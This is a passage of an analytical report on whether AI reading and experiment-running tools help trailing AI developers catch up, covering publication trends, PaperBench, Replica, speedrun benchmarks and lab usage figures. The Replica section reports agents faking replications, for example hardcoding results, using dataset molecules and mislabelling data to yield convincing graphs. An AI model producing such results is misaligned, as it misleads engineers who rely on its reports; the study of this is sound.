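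A company also loses less when a rival copies its safety tests than when a rival copies its training methods, but the two kinds of research sometimes overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, grew partly out of safety research. It then helped make ChatGPT a usable product. Trailing developers can therefore learn some useful methods from the leaders' safety papers, particularly for training models to follow instructions.

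Of the cutbacks in publication by large American companies, Meta's probably matters most to other trailing developers, because its earlier reports were among the few public accounts of training at very large scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in 2024, gave the rough composition of the training data: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. Meta published no such report for Llama 4.

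### Who writes the open literature

Researchers produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI. Universities wrote 68 percent of those with a known origin.

Researchers in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The number with contributors in the United States fell from 64 to 46 over the same period. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. The list covers all of AI, including computer vision, so it is only a loose guide to who publishes the best ideas about language models.

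Universities write most of the papers but build hardly any of the leading models. Epoch AI's list for 2025 has 87 notable models from industry and one from a university. Much of the open literature therefore describes methods that researchers could test only at small scale, and some of those methods will work less well than expected in a large training run. A detailed report from a company that has trained a large model is usually more useful to a competitor trying to catch up than a typical university paper.

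The main Chinese developers now publish many of these reports. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes the architecture and how the company spread the training across its chips. It also gives the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the total chip time, about 2.8 million hours. Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3.

Such reports can help a weak group approach the level of the best open developers. They are less able to help the best open developers reach the level of the leaders, because they do not contain the leaders' latest methods unless someone has rediscovered them.

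There are signs that this supply could shrink too. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, offered its Qwen3-Max model in 2025 only as a hosted service. A company that is behind gains attention and outside help by publishing, but it has more to lose as it gets closer to the front. OpenAI's history fits this explanation, but Meta became less open while it was falling behind.

Most of this work first reaches other developers through arXiv, a free online server for preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Preprints often appear months or years before formal publication (Magnur and Kejriwal 2026), so anyone who follows them sees new work sooner. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026) reports that the number of papers arXiv received in a month doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again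 in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years (Avasthi 2026).

Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has therefore limited submitters in every field to two new papers a month each while it improves its moderation. In late 2025, it had already begun requiring peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder noted that this rule does not cover ordinary research papers.

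Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' time instead of to how much science people are doing. The cap itself probably makes little difference to trailing developers, because few researchers have more than two papers a month worth reading, and a large lab can spread its papers over many submitters.

The growth in the number of papers matters more. Suppose that one in 50 preprints in the AI category was worth testing in 2024, and that the number of good ones has not changed since. Sixfold growth in preprints would lower the proportion to one in 300. Someone reading without a tool would have to look through six times as many papers to find the same ideas, so a good tool becomes more valuable to everyone, including the leading developers.

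Tools find relevant papers more easily than they judge which ones are sound. OpenScholar's preference for highly cited papers, for example, does not help it judge a preprint from last month. If a tool recommends a weak paper, a trailing developer wastes experiments on it. A leader with more compute can absorb more wasted experiments.

### What the literature leaves out

Many ideas are still public, including most of the basic designs of language models and a large body of work on improving them. The records do not show that the leaders have stopped publishing. Trailing developers have the most trouble finding the practical knowledge needed to turn these ideas into a strong model.

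To choose a data mixture, for example, a developer has to decide how much web text, code and mathematics to include, which documents to discard, and what to show the model late in training. The percentages Meta published for Llama 3 cover only the first of these decisions, and the leading companies do not publish even those for their current models. Open developers have closed some of the performance gap. Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI credits this to careful work on the data, such as removing duplicates and low-quality text.

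Leading developers also publish few training recipes. A recipe covers the order of the training stages, the settings for each, the tasks and grading rules for reinforcement learning, and what to do when a large run becomes unstable. A paper can explain a method correctly and leave out nearly all of this. Trailing developers can work out some of it from small experiments, but the right settings often change with the size of the model, so finding the rest takes large, expensive runs.

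Developers probably disclose failed experiments least of all. Researchers get little credit for publishing them, and a company that lists its dead ends saves its rivals money. DeepSeek's V3 report gives the cost of the final training run but explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and trials. The company's January 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model is a rare exception, with a short section on two approaches that did not work: grading each step of the model's reasoning, and a search method used in game-playing programs.

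Suppose a leading developer tests ten promising published methods and keeps only one. A research-synthesis tool would find all ten for a trailing developer and might summarize each well, but it could not identify the nine that failed unless someone had published those results. Withholding failed results therefore causes most of its delay when the trailing developer is trying to make a method work, after it has read the literature.

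## Controlled tests of reading and rebuilding machine-learning papers

Researchers have mostly used separate studies to test how well AI systems summarise papers and how well they rebuild the methods in them. The systems summarise research well enough that experts often prefer their answers to those of other experts. They have become much better at writing the code that a paper describes. They are less reliable at running the experiments that would show whether a method works, and some produce convincing graphs without testing the method.

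### Summarising the literature

In the best-known test of summarising, Asai and colleagues evaluated OpenScholar on 2,967 questions from experts in several sciences, including computer science. Experts also wrote 208 long answers for comparison. Sixteen expert judges preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 51 percent of the time when the tool used its own 8-billion-parameter model, and 70 percent of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search only 32 percent of the time. The study appeared in Nature in February 2026, but the system dates from 2024, and today's tools use much stronger models.

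OpenScholar's answers were two to three times as long as the experts', and the judges may have rewarded the extra papers and detail that a longer answer can hold rather than better selection or clearer explanation. Length alone was not enough to beat the experts, since the version with the small model also wrote at least twice as much as they did and only matched them. Still, the 70 percent figure does not show that the tool is better than an expert at deciding which papers matter.

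The judges also rated answers without testing the methods in them. An answer can be well organised and correctly cited but still recommend a method that fails. A developer choosing a training method wants to know specific things, such as whether a reported gain holds in a larger model.

Newer tests follow the same general approach. Ai2 developed OpenScholar's computer-science questions into ScholarQA-CS2, which is now part of AstaBench, Ai2's test suite for research agents. The search company Perplexity has a test of deep-research agents called DRACO. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 led 13 models on it with 86.4 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). DRACO covers deep research in general, so the score is only loose evidence about machine-learning papers. But current tools can very likely produce a decent overview of a machine-learning topic.

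### PaperBench

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 to test whether AI agents can rebuild research from scratch. An agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and must write the code, run the experiments and reproduce the paper's main results. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code.

Each paper's authors helped write a marking scheme for it. Together the 20 schemes contain 8,316 small items, and a language model marks each one. Some items are for writing a particular piece of code correctly, others for code that runs, and others for results that match the paper's.

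The best agent in 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6 percent. o1 led for the first few hours because it wrote code quickly, but it then nearly stopped improving and the people overtook it.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has a PaperBench score of 93.0 percent. This score is not directly comparable with the 2025 result, which was less than a quarter as high, because the two come from different tests. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, says in its notes that it used the "Code-Dev" version, which marks only the items about writing code and drops those about running it and matching the results. Qwen also used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged three runs of up to 12 hours each.

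A fairer starting point is o1's 2025 score on the Code-Dev version, 43.4 percent. Scores on writing code have therefore roughly doubled, though the change of judge makes the comparison somewhat uncertain. The 93.0 percent score does not show that the model can reproduce nearly all of a paper's results, because a program can contain every component the paper describes and still have one wrong setting that ruins the outcome.

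Qwen lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5 percent, Claude Fable 5 at 88.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3. The differences among the top three are probably too small to mean much, especially since Qwen warns that fallbacks may have affected Fable 5's results. The gain between Alibaba's own models is much larger, from 64.8 percent for Qwen3.7-Max to 93.0 for its successor. Alibaba has released the new model's weights, so other trailing developers with the hardware to run it can use it.

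When it launched Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba (2026) made the stronger claim that the model had reproduced published experiments and then devised methods that outperformed those in the original papers. Alibaba named no papers and gave no figures in the announcement, so the claim adds little to the benchmark result.

### Replica and the shortcuts that agents took

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) covered experiments as well as code. It introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, an agent received a paper with one results figure blacked out and had to recreate the figure by running the experiment. It had an hour, internet access and a seventh of a high-end H200 chip. If the original experiment was too large for this, the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

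They also trained their own agent, Faraday, starting from a 27-billion-parameter open-weight Alibaba model. Faraday decides what to do and delegates much of the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. They compared Faraday with Codex alone and with Claude Opus 4.8.

Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. The fairer comparison is on 68 tasks it had not seen, from papers applying AI to other sciences. Faraday beat both competitors on 60 percent of these, and its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than Codex's. Falck and colleagues also let Claude rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times based on earlier attempts. This barely helped, so poor instructions alone do not explain Codex's weakness.

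Falck and colleagues read the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest and found that the other agents had often avoided the experiment the figure depended on.

- One paper describes a program that repeatedly modifies itself and keeps the best versions. A competing agent wrote in a supposedly improved version by hand and skipped the search.
- Another paper tests whether Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, can apply the skills it has learned to new tasks. Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the new tasks.
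- For a paper on generating molecules, Codex built a model that could not generate any, so it took every molecule in its figure from the existing dataset.
- A materials paper tests whether a model trained on low-temperature data also works at high temperatures. Codex labelled two datasets "low" and "high" but produced both with a program that ignored temperature.

These shortcuts could harm a trailing developer more than an obvious failure would. Engineers who see a graph like the one in the paper may conclude that the method works on their system and put it into a large training run. They would have to read the code to catch the problem, which would take up some of the time the agent saved. The examples don't show how common the shortcuts are, because Falck and colleagues chose them from the cases that most favoured Faraday.

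The scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5.5 marked the attempts using a scheme that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for each task. Falck and colleagues measured how closely its rankings matched those of human experts, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Agreement was only 0.19 between the AI judge and the experts, and only 0.30 between pairs of experts, so people also find it hard to say which replication is best. The study used tasks on which two versions of the AI judge disagreed strongly, so agreement may be better on ordinary tasks.

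Faraday was also trained to get high ratings from this judge. In a separate check on 41 of its attempts, human experts preferred Faraday's work to both competitors' in 29. But the judge had favored Faraday by a wide margin in all 41, so the check does not establish that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

Every agent did worse on newer papers. Among the machine-learning topics, papers on language models were the hardest and those on classical statistics the easiest. This pattern may matter more for catching up than which agent won, because a developer trying to catch up mostly wants to rebuild recent work on language models.

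### Reproducing known training improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

The contributors publish their code and often cite their inspirations, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much of their progress came from other people's research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified each record by the source of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Substantially adapted techniques made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented for the competition a further 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the directly borrowed techniques account for a little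 over half of the total speedup.

Borrowing mattered most at the start, as the economic models of catch-up predict. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. But the records omit the ideas people tried and abandoned, so they do not show how much work it took to find the useful ones.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the records into a test. An agent starts with the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

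share recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

where t_old and t_new are the training times of the two records and t_agent is the agent's time. If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues varied how much information they gave the agents about the new record. Without any hint, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. With pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language), OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent. With a short text in the style of a research paper, it recovered 12 to 25 percent, depending on how it searched for solutions. The best result, 46 percent, came from combining the pseudocode, a plain description and the paper-style text.

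The poor result for the paper-style hint suggests that much of the work of rebuilding a method remains even with a good summary of it. Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence in another experiment, on a record that depended on a software module probably too new for the models to know about. They gave the agents an article explaining the module, with examples, and the agents did slightly worse than without it. The extra reading seems to have distracted them.

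Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. This sequential test resembles a real project more closely than the 19 separate tasks do.

All these models are now old, but detailed technical advice still helps much newer ones. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tested agents on writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agents more often produced kernels that were both correct and fast when they had design guidance from experts. GPT-6 Astra still came first of the five models, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still came last, so the guidance did not put weaker models ahead of stronger ones.

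Newer models have also made much more progress on the speedrun itself. The start-up Prime Intellect used a variant in which agents try to reduce the number of training steps while changing little except the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May 2026, beating a human baseline of 2,990. By then, it and GPT-5.5 had used about 10,000 training runs between them.

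Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment with 153 attempts by 18 models. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had concentrated too much on other people's published attempts, so it gave the new agents no internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting method and the record.

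Four of the models also appear in Qwen's PaperBench results, and the two rankings are very different.

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score (%) | Speedrun gap closed after 24 hours (%) | Speedrun gap closed by the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | 9 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 19 | 35.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | 41 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 | 16 | 39.4 |

Fable 5 was already far ahead after one day, but the final column overstates its lead because Fable 5's best attempt lasted almost nine days and Qwen3.8-Max's lasted two. Results also vary a lot between attempts by the same model, so small differences in the table mean little.

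Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same successful ideas, all similar to methods in the literature. The models differed in how well they tested the ideas. Weaker ones dropped a method after a single unlucky run, or treated a bug in their own code as proof that the method was bad. Grok 4.5 discarded a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

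This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that reading is the main obstacle, at least for a problem this well studied. The models already knew the relevant literature from training, and better access to it would not have fixed their experiments. The large differences are in rebuilding, one of the three stages that make up a follower's lag. A trailing developer may therefore gain more from a strong general-purpose agent than from a tool that only reads, if it can get access to one.

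### What the tests leave open

Memorisation may partly explain any of these results. PaperBench's papers date from 2024, and a model trained since then may have been trained on both the papers and their code. Forbidding the agent to look up the code doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The speedrun's records are public too. Zhao and colleagues point out that their agents performed too poorly to have simply memorised the solutions, but that argument weakens as scores rise.

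Memory could explain why agents do worse on newer papers, since models have seen less discussion of them. Falck and colleagues suggest this, but they also note that newer papers tend to use more compute and are harder to scale down. They ran a further test with eight papers, three of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to eight hours and eight B300 chips, enough to run the experiments at full size. Faraday outscored Claude on five of the eight papers, but eight tasks are too few to separate the effects of memory and scale.

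The experiments are also tiny by industrial standards. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max has about 19,000 times as many. Some small-scale discoveries do carry over to larger models. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. But an hour-long test on part of a chip can't show whether an agent could diagnose a large training run that becomes unstable after three weeks.

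A bigger problem for the claim about catch-up is that in none of these tests does an agent have to recover a method that its inventor has withheld. The agent has the paper in PaperBench and Replica, and in the speedrun it can draw on years of public work on the same problem.

The closest attempt is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which used two unpublished conference papers. Agents received each paper's central question, but not its answer, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results and clearly rejected both. A second model, with different supporting software, failed in the same way.

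Two papers are a very small sample, and answering an open research question is harder than finding a method that is known to exist. A trailing developer can often see from a rival's new model that some improvement is possible, and sometimes roughly what kind.

### An experiment with a withheld method

A direct test would need the help of a leading developer. The company would choose about 20 of its unpublished methods and give an independent organisation the code, a written description and the measured benefit of each. Papers under a six-month embargo would be suitable, because the company intends to release them anyway. The organisation would exclude the company's own models from the test, because they might have learned about the methods from internal documents.

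Agents, or small teams of people working with agents, would then try to obtain the same benefit. They would all start from the same code and have the same amount of compute. The organisers would assign them at random to four groups:

- one with no access to the literature;
- one with an ordinary search engine for papers;
- one with a research-synthesis tool;
- one with the unpublished paper itself.

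The organisers could score the results with the speedrun formula and record how long each group took to recover, say, half of the benefit. If the groups needed 14, 12, 10 and 3 weeks, the research-synthesis tool would have saved two weeks compared with ordinary search. Withholding the paper would still have delayed a follower with the tool by seven weeks. Repeating the experiment with ten times the compute would show whether the slower groups lacked ideas or only the compute to test them.

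The experiment would be large but feasible. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 percent, the organisers would need about 93 attempts in each of the four groups, or 372 in all. That is about two and a half times as many as Prime Intellect ran. The organisers would have to spread the attempts over all 20 methods, since a hundred attempts at one method would provide little evidence about the others.

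The choice of methods would probably remain the weakest part of the design. A company would be most willing to lend the methods it least minded losing, and outsiders might soon have found these anyway. The experiment could then understate how effective secrecy is for the methods that matter most.

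## Who uses the tools and who gains from them

Academic scientists use AI largely for reading and writing, while researchers at OpenAI use it largely to write code, fix technical problems and monitor training runs. If rebuilding a method takes longer than reading about it, AI is helping OpenAI with the slower part of the work. But nobody has yet measured leaders and followers in the same way. Evidence about followers comes mostly from academics' papers, while evidence about leaders comes mostly from the companies themselves.

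### Academic researchers

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more expertise.

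In the accompanying survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists, because they had enrolled in OpenAI's plan for academics. The study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The publisher Wiley surveyed a broader group of 2,430 researchers in 2025 for its *ExplanAItions* study. In that survey, 84 percent used AI, up from 57 percent a year earlier, but the share worried about inaccurate or invented output also rose, from 51 to 64 percent.

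The best evidence on which academics benefit most comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to identify later abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such paper onwards, and compared each adopter's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

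Adopters' output of papers rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The increase was larger for people who probably write in a second language. On arXiv, it was 43.0 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

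These estimates may be too high. Someone having a productive year writes more papers, and so has more chances to be identified as an adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. They also excluded the core AI fields from this analysis so that the general growth of AI research would not distort it.

Paper output is a poor measure of progress in building models, which is a bigger problem for the claim about catch-up. A university could write 43 percent more papers without training a better model. Much of the gain probably comes from easier writing in English, but poor English was not what kept developers from the frontier.

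Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which created a natural experiment. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare visitors who arrived from Bing with those who came from Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3 percent more often. The papers they opened had fewer citations and a median age about two months lower. Authors who adopted language models also cited work that was four and a half months newer on average.

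So even an early tool seems to have directed people to newer and less famous work, which is what a trailing developer would want. But the effect is modest, and a reading list two months younger does not mean its reader learned about each method two months sooner. The data also end before deep-research tools existed, and today's tools may have much larger effects.

In the same study, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. The pattern also held for reviewers' scores on 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. Polished writing is therefore no longer a useful sign of good research. This probably hurts inexperienced groups more, because experienced groups can judge a paper by its experiments.

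*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers a much longer period. They used a language model to find AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, Physics World reports. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

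These ratios are far larger than the increases that Kusumegi and colleagues found, probably in part because ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to use AI. Most of the period also predates language models, so scientists used much of the AI to analyse data, not to read papers. The data do not include computer science.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied and a 22 percent fall in their engagement with one another's work. This finding and the broader reading that Kusumegi and colleagues observed could both be true, since individuals may read more widely while whole fields concentrate on the problems with the most data. A narrower field would do little harm to a developer that only wants to copy well-known methods. It would do more harm to one trying to rediscover methods that the leaders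 have kept secret, since that requires trying unusual ideas.

### Researchers at the leading companies

OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of how its own researchers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

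OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, four times the August figure, and that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. The fourfold increase fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

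The agents also became more reliable. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed, without human help, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

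The agents' performance still varied a lot by type of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers also complained to OpenAI about the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the study sampled, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

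OpenAI's agents have an advantage over research-synthesis tools because they can work inside the company's own systems. OpenAI reports that they are particularly good at fixing problems with its internal research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Much of what a company knows is in its code, its experiment logs and its employees' heads, and agents are helping OpenAI's researchers use that knowledge faster. A trailing developer's agents can do the same only with what that developer already knows.

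Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmarks used, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

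METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. The company evidently thinks that knowing how it does research with AI would itself help a competitor.

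Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, although agents were automating some parts of it, according to Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's view may be shifting. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

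These reports do not necessarily contradict one another. Agents can do a great deal of work without speeding up a project much if it is waiting for something else, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose a project at a leading company takes six weeks of people's work and four weeks of waiting for experiments. Agents that halve the people's work would cut the total from ten weeks to seven, making the project 1.4 times as fast. At a university with fewer chips, the experiments might take 12 weeks. The same agents would then cut the total from 18 weeks to 15, making the project only 1.2 times as fast.

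### What the same agents would cost a university

If a researcher used agents at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, $2,400 a day, they would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. In recent years, the US National Science Foundation has offered small computer-science grants of up to that amount for three years, and the grants usually have to cover students' pay as well. A group of ten researchers would need $6 million a year for agents.

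OpenAI's true costs are lower because it does not pay its own list prices. The university would have to pay them, which makes the comparison worse for it. Matching the heaviest users would be even harder. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day. At that rate, the whole grant would last 26 days.

Falling prices will help university groups. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If agents follow the same trend, a day of agent work that now costs $2,400 will cost about $185 in a year, or $46,000 for a year of working days. A university group could afford that for one or two people. They would then have roughly the agent support that an OpenAI researcher had in October 2026, though OpenAI would presumably be using more and stronger agents by then.

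AI tools that read papers are much cheaper than those that run experiments. An answer from Scholar QA cost about 50 cents in its first weeks, so $2,400 would buy about 4,800 answers. Almost every group can afford to have AI read papers for it, including the many that can't afford to have AI run experiments all day.

### Access to the tools

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. Within a month, OpenAI extended access to the $20 plan, with a limit of ten reports a month. It is now giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. Subscription prices are therefore a minor obstacle to reading research with these tools, at least for academics in countries where OpenAI operates.

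OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. Individuals can easily evade such restrictions. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. A company would find it harder to run thousands of agents through borrowed accounts undetected.

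Open-weight tools give these developers a legal alternative. OpenScholar's 8-billion-parameter model, which roughly matched human experts in tests reported in its own paper, can run on one good graphics card, although searching its full collection of papers takes a much larger machine. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in September 2025, seven months after OpenAI released deep research. It uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters at a time, so it needs less computing power to run. It scored 32.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's tool at launch. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 43.4 percent to OpenAI's 51.5.

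Open-weight tools also appeal to companies that compete with OpenAI or Google, because a company can run the tool on its own machines and search internal notes and code without sending them to a rival. Its questions stay private too, and the papers it asks about could reveal a good deal about its plans.

Restrictions on access therefore do little to slow the reading of research. They matter more for agents that do experiments, because the leading companies make the best ones and can also use models they have not released. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model in October, and METR's review of Anthropic also covered unreleased models. There is little public information on how long the companies' own researchers have such models before customers do. If the gap is three months, even a follower with unlimited money would always be using agents three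 months behind those of the leading companies.

OpenAI's researchers value good agents highly. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But this is weak evidence of how disadvantaged followers are, because most followers have agents of some kind and lack only the best ones.

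### Do the tools level differences or widen them?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the best workers gained very little.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave an AI adviser to randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

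The two jobs differ in how much judgement the user needs. The support workers received suggestions for familiar problems, many of which their best colleagues had already solved. The business owners received plenty of plausible advice and had to decide which of it to act on. Finding and understanding papers is more like the support work, while choosing which of ten methods to put into an expensive training run is much more like the business owners' task.

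OpenAI's own figures suggest that access to AI tools alone does not lead people to use them equally. In August, the heaviest-using tenth of its research organisation each used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over ten times the median for the same organisation. Some of the difference reflects people's jobs, since OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. But some of it probably comes from skill at finding work for agents to do, which a trailing developer cannot get by subscribing to the tools.

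The data support the view that AI tools narrow the gaps among academics. Researchers who write in a second language seem to gain the most, and AI search leads people to newer work. But the data don't support the same conclusion about universities and the leading companies, because OpenAI is spending more on agents for one researcher than many research groups spend in total.

Smaller firms are the hardest to assess because none of these studies covers them. A start-up with five engineers and nobody to follow the literature should gain a lot from a cheap reading tool. It can also buy agents from the leading companies, whose terms forbid customers from using the output to build competing models. Whether such a firm gains more than a leader probably depends on its engineers' experience, as in the Kenyan study.

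Meta has large amounts of compute, experienced researchers and its own models, so it should gain from the tools much as the leaders do. Agents that can run experiments might help Meta more than reading tools do, but there is no public evidence that they help it more than they help OpenAI.

The Chinese companies have good reading tools of their own and experienced staff to act on what they read. The large gains that Kusumegi and colleagues found for authors in Asia are not evidence about these companies, because they come from academics outside core AI and probably have a lot to do with help writing in English. The companies' agents matter more than their reading tools, and so far tests of how well agents run experiments favour the leaders' models.

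Even so, as in the earlier economic model, such a company could fall further behind in index points while its lag in months shrank. If faster rebuilding cut its lag from seven months to six but the leader's pace doubled, roughly as METR estimated for Anthropic on well-defined tasks, the gap would grow from 8.2 points to 14.

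## Case histories: how followers reproduced leading results

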